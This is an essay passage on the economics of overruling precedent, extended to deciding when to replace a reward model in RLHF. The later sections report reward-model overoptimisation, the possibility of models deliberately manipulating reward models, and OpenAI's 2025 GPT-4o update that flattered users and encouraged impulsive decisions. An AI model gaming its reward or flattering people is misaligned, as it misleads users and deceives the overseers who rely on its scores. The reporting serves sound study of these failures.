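4. The next court faces the same situation with the new reach.

If precedent covers no cases at the start, a tough ruling has no effect on later courts, so every court is lenient. If precedent already covers some cases, a court free to rule either way must weigh the benefit of leniency today against the benefit of committing later courts to toughness.

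In a numerical example from Anderlini and colleagues, a tough ruling is worth 15 and a lenient one 5 when judged before people act. After they act, a tough ruling is still worth 15, but a lenient one is worth 20. Each court gives its own case a fifth of the weight and all later cases four-fifths. A lenient ruling therefore gains the court (20 − 15) × 1/5 = 1 in its own case. If later courts are lenient whenever they are free to be, a tough ruling gains it (15 − 5) × 4/5 = 8 in later cases, multiplied by the increase in precedent's reach.

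Precedent starts with a reach of 81/256, or about 32%. The first tough ruling by a free court raises this to 56%, and the next raises it to 75%. At 56%, a tough ruling adds almost 19 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to the court, more than the 1 it would gain from leniency. At 75%, another tough ruling would add less than 12 points, worth only about 0.93, so every free court from then on is lenient and the law stops developing.

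The law therefore moves toward the efficient result without reaching it. The benefit of leniency in the present case never shrinks, while the benefit of constraining later courts falls as precedent comes to cover most cases. In the example, the average case ends up worth 12.5 when viewed in advance, compared with 5 if courts ignored precedent and 15 if they were always tough.

Even this much progress is slow. A court that expected the next free court to be tough would prefer to be lenient now and leave the unpopular ruling to its successor. In equilibrium, free courts therefore choose at random. In the example, free courts are tough only about 18% of the time at first and about 10% of the time after the first success, so precedent takes about 32 cases on average to reach its final extent.

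Some of the model's assumptions favor stare decisis. In the model, lenient rulings never become precedents, but a real court that excuses one borrower makes it easier for the next to ask for the same treatment. Anderlini and colleagues also assume that people go to court even when they can foresee the ruling, which they admit is unappealing. Under the settlement condition, those people should settle instead, and precedent would not develop at all.

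The evidence Anderlini and colleagues cite supports their model only loosely. Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't sue in tort for a purely financial loss and have to protect themselves by contract. Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Andrei Shleifer followed the rule through 35 years of American cases. In some states, courts converged on it for about 20 years from 1970, then began allowing more and more exceptions in the early 1990s. Anderlini and colleagues say that their model also produces more leniency over time, but in their example only the courts that are free to choose become more lenient. Across all cases, lenient rulings fall from about 56% to 25%, because precedent leaves fewer courts free.

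The most important assumption is that a court follows any precedent that covers its case. A court tempted to be lenient might be just as tempted to overrule the precedent that forbids leniency. Stare decisis can solve the problem only if judges have some reason to respect it.

### A bargain between rival judges

Cameron and Kornhauser, joined by Giri Parameswaran for the version published in 2019, offer such a reason. They imagine a court with two groups of judges who disagree about where to draw a line. Each case goes to a single judge from one group or the other, and no one can force her to follow precedent. All the judges care about the outcome of every case, including those they don't decide.

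Their example is easier to follow with speeds in place of their abstract units. A strict judge thinks that drivers should pay for an accident if they were going faster than 50 miles an hour, and a lenient judge would set the limit at 70. They disagree only about speeds in between. Suppose that half of the disputed cases involve a driver going 55 and the other half a driver going 65, and that each judge hears half of each kind. When a case comes out wrong in a judge's eyes, she suffers a loss equal to the distance between the driver's speed and her own limit. If both judges instead applied a shared limit of 60, their losses would be smaller:

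| Driver's speed and judge hearing the case | Strict judge's loss, own limits | Lenient judge's loss, own limits | Strict judge's loss, shared limit | Lenient judge's loss, shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, strict judge | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 55, lenient judge | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 65, strict judge | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 65, lenient judge | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each judge still thinks half of the cases come out wrong, but the shared limit halves her average loss. The strict judge now excuses drivers who were going 55 miles an hour, which she considers close cases. In return, the lenient judge stops making what the strict judge considers a plain mistake, excusing drivers who were going 65.

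The exchange works because a judge minds an error more the further the case lies from her own line. If she minded every error equally, she would be no better off under the shared limit and would have no reason to compromise. The assumption seems reasonable for questions of degree, such as how fast is too fast, but less plausible when a judge objects to the rule itself. For example, a judge who thinks the Constitution gives the President complete control over the executive branch may not regard some violations as much milder than others.

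The judges also have to keep the bargain. In any single case, a judge does best by applying her own limit and hoping that her colleague applies the shared one. If both do this, the bargain is gone and both are worse off than if they had kept it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A judge will apply the shared limit only if she expects that breaking the bargain would end it and she cares enough about later cases. In a 2015 draft, Cameron and Kornhauser worked through an example with two equal groups of judges and a shared limit halfway between their preferred ones. They found that each judge must value the next case at least eight-ninths as much as the present one. The hardest case for a judge to decide against her own view is one right at the shared limit, because it is the furthest from her own limit of all the cases she must concede.

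When judges are less patient than that, they may still reach a partial bargain. The strict judge could excuse anyone going less than 55 and the lenient judge could make anyone going more than 65 pay, with each following her own view in between. Each judge would concede the cases that matter least to her and gain those that matter most, so small concessions bring much of the benefit.

This explanation suits the federal courts of appeals better than the Supreme Court. Appeals panels change from case to case, so a judge who ignores her colleagues' precedents today can expect them to ignore hers soon. Stare decisis is close to absolute on those courts, though partly because the full court can enforce it. On the Supreme Court, the same nine justices hear almost every case. A majority that expects to remain in control for twenty years gains little from the minority's promise to respect its precedents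 later.

### When judges keep overruling one another

Gennaioli and Shleifer model judges who make no such bargain. In their example, an unleashed dog has bitten someone, and the court has to decide how aggressive a dog must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before its owner is liable. Some judges favor owners, some favor victims and some favor neither. Overruling takes effort, so a judge leaves a precedent alone unless it is far enough from the rule she would choose.

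If the judges' views are close together, the first precedent lasts forever. If their views are further apart, judges who favor owners and judges who favor victims overrule each other, and the law swings back and forth unless a neutral judge set the first precedent. If their views are further apart still, neutral judges also start overruling the other two groups, and later judges from those groups overrule the neutral judges.

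These swings cause harm even if the rule is right on average. Suppose leashing a harmless dog is as bad as leaving a dangerous one loose. The best threshold is then 0.5, and the loss from any threshold *A* is proportional to *A*² + (1 − *A*)², which is 0.50 at the best threshold and 0.58 at either 0.3 or 0.7. A court that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 has an average threshold of 0.5, but the loss is always 16% higher than at a constant 0.5 because owners respond to the rule in force, not the average.

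A court that kept the threshold at 0.3 forever would cause the same loss of 0.58. In the basic version of the model, constant overruling therefore does no more harm on average than keeping whatever rule the first judge chose. Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that the stable rule may still be preferable because it is predictable and treats people equally. Their dog owners always know the current rule, so the calculation leaves out the harm to people who have to guess future rules, such as someone building kennels meant to last twenty years.

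The two models lead to opposite conclusions about polarized courts. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the law becomes more volatile as judges move further apart, because they have more reason to overrule each other. Cameron and Kornhauser find that rival judges become more likely to follow a common rule, because each has more to fear from the other's decisions and so more to gain from a bargain. Evidence from the Supreme Court favors Gennaioli and Shleifer, since Spriggs and Hansford found that the risk of overruling rose with ideological distance. This doesn't refute Cameron and Kornhauser, who were describing courts where different judges hear different cases.

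### Stable but vague

A court can follow its precedents faithfully and still be hard to predict. Suppose it has held for a century that a seller must take "reasonable care" in delivering goods, and no judge has ever questioned the rule. A hotel now sues a seller for leaving crates at an unguarded dock. The hotel's lawyers may put its chance of winning at 80% while the seller's lawyers put it at 40%, because they disagree about whether a reasonable seller would have left the crates there. The two sides will then go to trial even though the rule is stable.

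Landes and Posner note that a precedent could be so effective that people stop having the disputes it governs. Judges might then never cite it, and a citation count would miss its value. They think such precedents are rare, because a ruling specific enough to leave no room for argument covers few cases. Broad precedents seldom settle cases clearly, so the ones that last longest may be among the least helpful to someone trying to predict the outcome of her own case.

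The usual reply is that a vague rule becomes clearer as courts apply it. One court rules that leaving crates at an unguarded dock is careless, another that a locked yard is good enough, and a third that a camera can't replace a lock. Landes and Posner describe how a line of such decisions can develop into a rule with almost the force of a statute. The rule also gains authority because many judges have considered many lawyers' arguments. But this happens only if later courts follow the earlier decisions. If each judge decided afresh what was reasonable, a hundred rulings would help the hotel little more than one.

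In some areas of law, though, the rule never becomes very clear. Cameron and Kornhauser note that after hundreds of cases, American judges still disagree about what counts as "probable cause" for a search or an "unconscionable" contract. They suggest that such law may result from a partial bargain. In negligence cases, precedent establishes that some behavior is plainly careless and some plainly careful, but juries can decide either way about anything in between. That is still useful to someone who can stay well away from the middle, as a driver can by slowing down. A surgeon choosing between two risky operations may have no clearly safe option.

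A court may make itself more predictable by overruling a vague rule that has failed to become clearer. The Supreme Court gave this reason when it dropped its test for "traditional" government functions in the San Antonio transit case. The benefit depends on whether the new rule is clearer and whether people expect it to last. In the hotel's case, a new rule that moved the two estimates from 80% and 40% to 65% and 55% would allow the parties to settle and save $30,000 in trial costs. But if the hotel's lawyers thought the next judges would probably restore the old rule, the estimates might stay as far apart as before.

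## Weighing the costs: when overruling pays

A court deciding whether to overrule a precedent has to consider how sure it is that the new rule is better, how much disruption the change will cause, and how long the new rule is likely to last. The formula below combines these quantities. It is a simplified illustration, and no court uses it.

### A simple formula

Suppose a court is considering whether to abandon the doorstep rule and make sellers bear the loss when a thief takes a parcel. The court thinks the new rule is better with probability *p*. Society gains *g* a year if the new rule is better and loses *g* a year if it is worse. The expected gain is therefore *pg* − (1 − *p*)*g*, or (2*p* − 1)*g*, a year.

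To compare a yearly gain with a one-time cost, economists divide it by a discount rate *r*, which measures how much less a benefit is worth if it comes a year later. At 5%, a gain of 10 a year forever is worth 200 today. If *K* is the switching cost, which is mostly reliance cost, the court should overrule when

(2*p* − 1)*g*/*r* > *K*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/2 + *rK*/(2*g*).

With *g* = 10, *r* = 0.05 and *K* = 100, the threshold is 75%. At that probability the expected gain is 5 a year, which is worth 100 today, equal to the switching cost. If the court could reduce *K* to 20, perhaps by exempting past sales, the threshold would be 55%.

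A judge who thinks a precedent is probably wrong puts *p* above 50%. In this formula, the strength of stare decisis is the distance between 50% and the threshold, which is 25 percentage points in the first example and 5 in the second. A judge who is 70% sure the precedent is wrong should follow it in the first example and overrule it in the second. If *K* is above 200, she should follow the precedent even if she is certain it is wrong. *Kimble*, the case about expired patents, may have been such a case, since the rule no longer did much harm each year.

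The formula assumes that the court would lose as much by being wrong as it would gain by being right. Suppose instead that the new rule would bring a gain of 10 a year if better but a loss of 30 a year if worse. The threshold would then be 77.5%, even with a switching cost of 20.

### Past harm and age

The formula leaves out harm that a precedent has already done. If the doorstep rule has cost buyers 10 a year for 50 years, overruling it won't undo the 500 they have lost. Applying the new rule to past thefts would let some buyers recover their money, but shops would lose as much as the buyers gained.

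Past harm is still useful evidence of future harm, unless circumstances have changed. Suppose parcel lockers have replaced most doorstep deliveries, cutting the rule's harm from 10 a year to 1. With a switching cost of 20, the threshold rises from 55% to 100%.

But courts can't treat everything in the past as irrelevant. If a court gives in to the temptation that Anderlini, Felli and Riboni describe, and weakens a patent because the research money is already spent, it should count the research that other companies then abandon as a future loss.

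A rule's age doesn't change the threshold either, as long as *K* and *g* grow in proportion. If shops send twice as many parcels, the doorstep rule may do twice as much harm, but twice as many shops may also have relied on it. With *g* at 20 and *K* at 200, the threshold is still 75%. This is consistent with Spriggs and Hansford's finding that the risk of overruling hardly changes with age, though they studied what the Supreme Court does and not what it should do.

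The threshold rises if reliance on a rule grows faster than the harm it does, and falls if the harm grows faster. A rule's age can also affect *p*. If many judges have examined a rule and found it sound, a court has more reason to think it right, but it learns little from judges who followed the rule only because they had to.

### The risk of a second reversal

So far the new rule has lasted forever. Suppose instead that there is a chance *s* each year that a later court will restore the old rule. The expected gains then shrink both because they come later and because they may stop, so *r* + *s* replaces *r*:

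*p* > 1/2 + (*r* + *s*)*K*/(2*g*).

If *s* is 0.05, the new rule will last 20 years on average. When the old rule returns, people will also have to adjust a second time. The table shows the thresholds if that second change costs as much as the first:

| Assumption about the new rule | *K* = 100 | *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts forever | 75% | 55% |
| It has a 5% yearly risk of reversal | 100% | 60% |
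| The same risk, counting the cost of a second change | Overruling never pays | 65% |

For most precedents the risk is far smaller. Spriggs and Hansford found a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,800 for an average precedent, which would raise the 75% threshold by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the risk can be substantial when a decision divides the Court. In their most extreme example, a precedent had a 19.6% chance of surviving 50 years, equivalent to a yearly risk of about 3.3%. A court that expected its new rule to be that vulnerable would need to be 91% sure before overruling.

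The calculation assumes that later courts reverse the new rule whether or not it is better, as they might after a change of majority. If they reversed it only after it proved worse, overruling would be safer because reversal would limit the damage from a mistake.

Courts usually discuss what is wrong with the old decision, but Gentithes argues that the Supreme Court should also consider the decision that may replace it. Gentithes is concerned with the legitimacy of a court whose members change, because citizens need assurance that its decisions are more than the justices' whims.

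A court may be able to reduce both the switching cost and the risk of reversal by changing the law gradually. *Stare Decisis* (Fernandez and Ponzetto, 2010) models judges who have to argue that their decisions are consistent with precedent, which becomes harder the more they change. Each judge therefore changes the law only a little, and the law tends to become more efficient over time, even without new information. If judges could only obey a precedent strictly or discard it completely, the model would predict large, abrupt swings in the law.

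Gradual change works best for questions of degree. A court can raise the standard of care for drivers a little at a time. Kornhauser cites work by Blume and Rubinfeld showing that the court should move only part of the way when people have to pay to adjust. But a court can't move gradually from negligence to strict liability, because it has to choose one or the other.

### When people have to adjust

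The formula compares only the cost of keeping a wrong rule with the cost of changing it. Kornhauser thought such an analysis might leave out something important, because both costs can depend on how people respond to the court. He built one model in which the world changes and another in which judges disagree about values.

The model of a changing world builds on the example of Henry and Liza. Walking becomes more valuable until strict liability is a better rule than negligence, and everyone can foresee the date when this will happen. If people could adjust at no cost, the court should change the rule on that date.

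Now suppose adjusting is expensive. Under strict liability, pedestrians no longer bear the cost of accidents with careful drivers, so they walk more. Drivers should drive less, but a driver who would have to move closer to work may put off the move for several years. Until drivers adjust, the roads have more pedestrians and just as many cars, and the losses can be greater than under the old rule. So the court may do better to keep the negligence rule until drivers are ready to adjust. Kornhauser measures the strength of stare decisis by how long the court delays the change.

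The case for delay depends on two groups making choices that affect each other. If only drivers' choices mattered, the court could make them pay for all the harm they caused and let them decide when to adjust.

The formula can also justify a delay when the harm from the old rule is growing. Suppose the court is certain that the old rule has just become the worse one, and that the harm starts at zero and grows by 1 a year. With *K* = 100 and *r* = 0.05, delaying the change by a year saves about 5, so the court should wait about five years, until the harm reaches 5 a year. Overruling at once would be worse than waiting but better than never overruling.

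Kornhauser also found that predictable law can make people behave worse. Suppose nobody knows whether driving will be very valuable, and people can adjust at no cost. Drivers drive too much if the court commits itself to negligence, and pedestrians walk too much if it commits itself to strict liability. If the court commits itself to neither rule, both groups may be more moderate because either might have to pay. In some circumstances this uncertainty is better for society than a fixed rule.

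His model of disagreement over values starts with two people who must each choose left or right, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. A judge who prefers left still has a good reason to follow a precedent for right. If each judge applied her own preference, people couldn't coordinate, because they wouldn't know in advance which judge's preference would apply to them. In the formula, *g* is small here because the two conventions are almost equally good, while *K* is large.

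The coordination argument is weaker when the parties' interests conflict. In another of Kornhauser's examples, one stable outcome gives the parties 5 and 3, and the other gives them 2 and 5. A judge who favors the second party may accept some legal uncertainty for the chance to get that party 5 instead of 3. Kornhauser therefore thinks the argument works best in areas such as contract and property. If the rule about who bears a risk is stable, a buyer and a seller can adjust the price to account for it.

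### Waiting for more cases

Even if *p* is above the threshold, a court may do better to wait for more information. Suppose *p* is 60%, *g* is 10, *r* is 0.05 and *K* is 20. Overruling now and never reconsidering has an expected value of 20. Now suppose a case next year will show for certain which rule is better. Overruling now, and changing back if the new rule proves worse, has an expected value of about 89. Keeping the old rule for a year, and overruling only if the new one proves better, has an expected value of about 103. By waiting, the court gives up one year's expected gain but avoids the risk of changing the rule twice. In this example, waiting is better if the answer will come within about twelve years.

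Waiting doesn't help if the old rule keeps the information from emerging. Under the doorstep rule, buyers know they will lose, so they stop suing, and courts hear no evidence about whether sellers could have prevented the thefts cheaply. If the only way to find out is to try the new rule for a year, doing so is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 21%, even if the court thinks the new rule is probably worse. This result depends on generous assumptions. Few legal changes show their effects within a year, and a court that experimented often would make the law hard to predict.

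A court can also stop getting new information because it has stopped looking for it. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, model a high court that doesn't know the right outcome for a set of facts until it hears a case with those facts. Each ruling also gives some information about similar cases, which lower courts decide by analogy with the nearest precedents. As rulings accumulate, the court has less to learn from each new case, until another isn't worth hearing. It then stops taking cases in that area, and nothing in the model gives it a reason to start again, even though it has learned the right outcome for only a tiny share of possible facts.

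Callander and Clark suggest that new kinds of facts can reopen an area of law. In Maine, a colonial ordinance of 1647 gave landowners rights over beaches, and 19th-century courts more or less settled the matter. The public began to use beaches for leisure on a large scale only in the 20th century. The question returned to court in the 1980s, and the landowners won again. In Callander and Clark's model, a high court always discovers the right outcome in the cases it hears, so it has no reason to reverse itself. The model therefore helps explain when a court learns, but not what a court should do after a mistake.

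*Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) does allow for mistakes. In its model, a decision maker must permit or prohibit a series of activities without knowing where the right dividing line is. For example, a court might have to decide how long an employment contract can stop a worker from joining a competitor. It can spend resources to find the right limit, or it can guess. If precedent is binding, a court that has allowed a two-year ban must also allow any shorter one, even if it later learns that the right limit is one year.

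Chen and Eraslan find that binding precedent makes the court investigate more at first, because its mistakes will bind it. Later it investigates less, because it may be unable to use what it learns. Their measure of welfare counts the quality of the rulings but not the effort of investigating, which they assume the public doesn't bear. In a simplified version with two types of case, binding precedent can produce better rulings when investigation takes fairly little effort compared with the importance of the decisions. When investigation takes more effort, the court is more likely to guess, and binding precedent preserves its bad guesses. Binding precedent also does more harm than good if the public cares about the future but each judge cares only about the present case.

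These results show a weakness in the formula, which treats the quality of the earlier decision as fixed. If courts know that later courts will overrule whenever the formula favors it, they may take less care over their decisions. A somewhat higher threshold for overruling could therefore be worthwhile, even if it sometimes preserves a mistake. Chen and Eraslan don't show how much higher it should be, because they compare only precedents that a court can never violate with precedents that it can violate without penalty.

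### Whether a right can have a price

Many people would object to putting constitutional rights into a formula at all. A black child in a segregated school had a claim to equal treatment no matter how much it would cost the state to reorganize its schools.

Lash (2014), in *The cost of judicial error*, argues that some constitutional errors do so much harm that courts should correct them without applying stare decisis. For lesser errors, he would have courts weigh the harm of the error against the harm of overruling. He thinks a judge's theory of the Constitution properly affects both steps. In *Casey*, his example, the three justices thought *Roe* could have been wrong only about the strength of the state's interest in protecting the fetus, not about the woman's liberty. They therefore considered any error small, which made it easier to keep the precedent.

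The formula comes close to Lash's position when *g* is very large. With *g* = 1,000 and *K* = 100, the threshold is 50.25%, so a court should overrule almost as soon as it thinks the precedent is more likely wrong than right. But in the abortion cases, people on both sides thought that an error would be a grave injustice. With stakes that high, the switching cost hardly matters and the result depends almost entirely on *p*, so the formula does very little to restrain a new majority.

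A judge can use the formula without putting a dollar value on a right. If *r* is 5% and she is certain that the precedent is wrong, she only has to ask whether a year under it is worse than a twentieth of the disruption from changing it. But the people who suffer from the error are often not the people who would bear the disruption, and the formula adds up their losses regardless of who suffers them. A judge who thinks this matters has to decide whose losses count before she applies the formula.

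The judge may also be unsure which theory of law is right. Cox (2023) argues that a judge who is unsure should sometimes follow a theory other than the one she prefers. Suppose she thinks her preferred theory has a 70% chance of being right. Overruling would bring a gain of 10 a year if that theory is right and a loss of 40 a year if the other one is. The expected result is a loss of 5 a year, even before the switching cost, so she should keep the precedent. This calculation makes sense only if gains and losses under the two theories are in the same units, and it is hard to say what those units would be. Cox uses expected utility to illustrate the problem but does not claim to have solved it.

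### Judges who are too sure

Judges may also overestimate *p*. Suppose a judge's real chance of being right is only half as far above 50% as she thinks, so that when she feels 80% sure, she is right 65% of the time. With *K* = 100, she would need to feel completely certain to have the required 75% chance of being right. With *K* = 20, she would need to feel 60% sure.

Kornhauser credits Heiner's *Imperfect Decisions and the Law* (1986) with the argument that stare decisis is justified because decision makers are unreliable. Kornhauser compares the problem to a long calculation that different people get wrong in different ways, so that a simple approximation may serve them better. This is a good reason to follow a rule that works reasonably well across many cases, but not one that is badly wrong in most of them.

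The case before the court may also mislead a judge. She has heard in detail about one buyer and one stolen lamp, but very little about the thousands of other sales a new rule would affect. Sherwin argues that judges can counteract such biases by consulting precedents and looking for analogies in their facts, because this gives them a broader view of a proposed rule's effects. A judge gets this benefit from reading the earlier cases, even if she then decides to overrule them.

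The earlier court's judges may have been just as overconfident, so overconfidence is not a reason to trust them either. If two equally able courts considered the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, an outsider would put *p* close to 50%, which is too low to justify overruling at any positive switching cost. The later court needs a reason to think it is better placed than the earlier one. Better information or changed circumstances can be such a reason, but the arrival of judges with different values cannot.

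## When to replace a reward model

Two courts that disagree about a precedent often have the same evidence, but an AI developer that doubts a reward model can collect more by asking people to judge its trained model's current outputs. Other work depends on the old reward model, though, so the developer still has to decide whether a better one is worth the disruption. Researchers who study this problem don't compare reward models with precedents, but they have measured some quantities that courts can only guess.

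### What depends on a reward model

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that answers complaints about missing parcels. Its developers start with a language model that has already learned from sample replies, and train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of its replies. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

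Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either reply, and a 1-point lead means that they should pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

The developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the assistant writes *n* replies and the shop sends the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developers repeatedly adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

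The trained assistant depends on the reward model most directly. Deleting the reward model would not remove the habits the assistant learned from it, so developers would have to retrain the assistant. Comparisons between training runs also depend on the reward model, because its scores have no natural zero. A reply that scores 3 under the old reward model might score −1 under the new one and be no worse. The shop may also have a rule to release a new version only if the average score rises, and its staff and customers get used to the assistant's behavior.

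An error in a reward model can also reach developers who had no part in making the error, because anyone who reuses the model also adopts the judgments behind it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, used an open reward model that others had built.

### How its errors grow

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those that people compared. If longer replies were usually better in the comparisons, it may learn to reward length itself. This does little harm at first, but training then makes replies longer than any that people judged, and the scores keep rising after the replies have stopped improving. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training has moved the assistant to outputs that were rare or absent in the original data. Researchers call it overoptimisation when scores go up while real quality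 goes down.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then trained language models on the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold model's scores.

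They measured how far training had moved a model by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. Real quality, *R*, followed one formula for best-of-*n* sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling,

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

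Here *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at about 5.0 when *d* is 20. It falls to 3.1 at a distance of 40, and beyond about 55 the model is worse than before training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after picking from up to 1,000 outputs, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. Overoptimisation also occurs when developers train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits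 these methods too.

Using a gold model makes these experiments affordable but leaves another kind of error unmeasured, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. People may pick a reply because it looks helpful when it isn't, and a reward model that predicts their picks perfectly will reproduce the mistake. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

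### Retraining in rounds

The usual remedy is to stop after a while, have people compare the model's latest outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds raises real quality by *βd* log *k*. In the example above, at a distance of 40, four rounds would raise quality from 3.1 to about 17. Using two rounds instead of one adds 6.9, a third adds 4.1 and a fourth adds 2.9. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers had not tested.

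In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds. The model had 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a larger reward model again took the place of people. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and trained the language model against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random starting points.

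Retraining the reward model helped a great deal. With only the first model, quality collapsed to below its starting level once training had gone far enough. After four rounds, quality stayed above that level when training went equally far. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried. One four-round run took about 35 hours on a single high-end chip, plus 18 hours to score the results. A company using human judges would also have to pay them each time.

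Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, not just the latest, gave the best results. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since sampling from every round while keeping the total fixed did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. So a developer can replace a reward model and still benefit from the old judgments. But the gold model's standards never changed. If a company now wants accuracy more than politeness, old comparisons that favored politeness will make the new reward model favor it too much.

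Replacing the reward model did not reliably repair a language model that had already overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues got the most dependable results by restarting from the original language model every round. When they continued from the latest version, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Blending the latest version with its own starting point worked better on average, but it didn't fix the worst cases either. A developer that finds a serious error may therefore have to discard the language model's training as well as the reward model, which makes switching more expensive.

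### When new judgments are worth collecting

Developers who collect more comparisons of the same kind soon get little for their money. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much real quality can improve. It is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows, equal to *d*² in Gao's notation. Once *K* is larger than about log *M*, further training brings no reliable gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 12%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges.

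But their proof assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about which outputs are good, and in their experiments all the outputs came from the starting model. Fresh comparisons of a partly trained model's outputs, by contrast, cover the kinds of outputs it has learned to produce. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tests how much this matters by comparing a reward model trained once, one retrained after every 25,600 choices, and one updated after every 64. Retraining more often gives better results, but starting from scratch each time soon takes too much computing power, so the researchers' preferred method makes small adjustments to the existing reward model.

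In the best version, 100 variants of the reward model's final layers scored each pair of outputs, and the system requested a judgment on the pair whose scores varied most across the variants. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, it matched the results of a reward model trained once on 200,000. Extrapolating from this, the researchers expect a million judgments to match a billion used the older way. The judgments came from another reward model, which also graded the final results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who are inconsistent or easily flattered.

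Frequent updating does not help if the new judgments come from the system that needs correcting. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that score their own pictures. During training, a frozen scorer's agreement with outside raters fell from 0.76 to 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then updated the scorer at regular intervals using labels it had produced itself. Agreement peaked at 0.50 after the first update and at 0.19 after the fourth.

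Not every reward model needs updating during a training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward model against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced during training. The gap between reward and truth stayed about the same throughout, and the average reward never exceeded the language model's true accuracy. This is encouraging for questions with checkable answers, but it is weaker evidence about advice or style. In a related setting, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that regenerating the training labels as the model changed added 25% to 60% to the running time and brought no improvement, because the model's behavior hardly changed after about 250 steps.

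These results suggest that developers should decide when to refresh a reward model by checking it on current outputs rather than on a fixed schedule. A few hundred comparisons can be enough. Suppose the shop's reward model agreed with people on 75% of 400 comparisons when it was new. If it agrees on only 65% of 400 comparisons of the assistant's latest replies, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. However, average agreement can still miss the most important errors. Wolf and colleagues point out that training is especially sensitive to mistakes among the highest-scoring outputs, so the sample should include plenty of those outputs.

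### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly because of how the company had combined its reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people. The updated model was sycophantic. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

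OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the trial, which it later called the wrong decision. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. If people reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

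The release began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

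This error was serious, but it was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the old model and users had only had a few days to get used to the new one. OpenAI had released several changes together and could not tell exactly which had caused the problem, so it rolled back the whole update. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

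### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI found the next change harder to make. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's consumer versions. Many users were unhappy, as Willison (2025) described in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. VentureBeat reported that customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans could keep the old models for 60 days. Most other users lost them as soon as they got GPT-5.

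The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (reproduced in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat reported that within a week GPT-4o was again a standard option for all paying users, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

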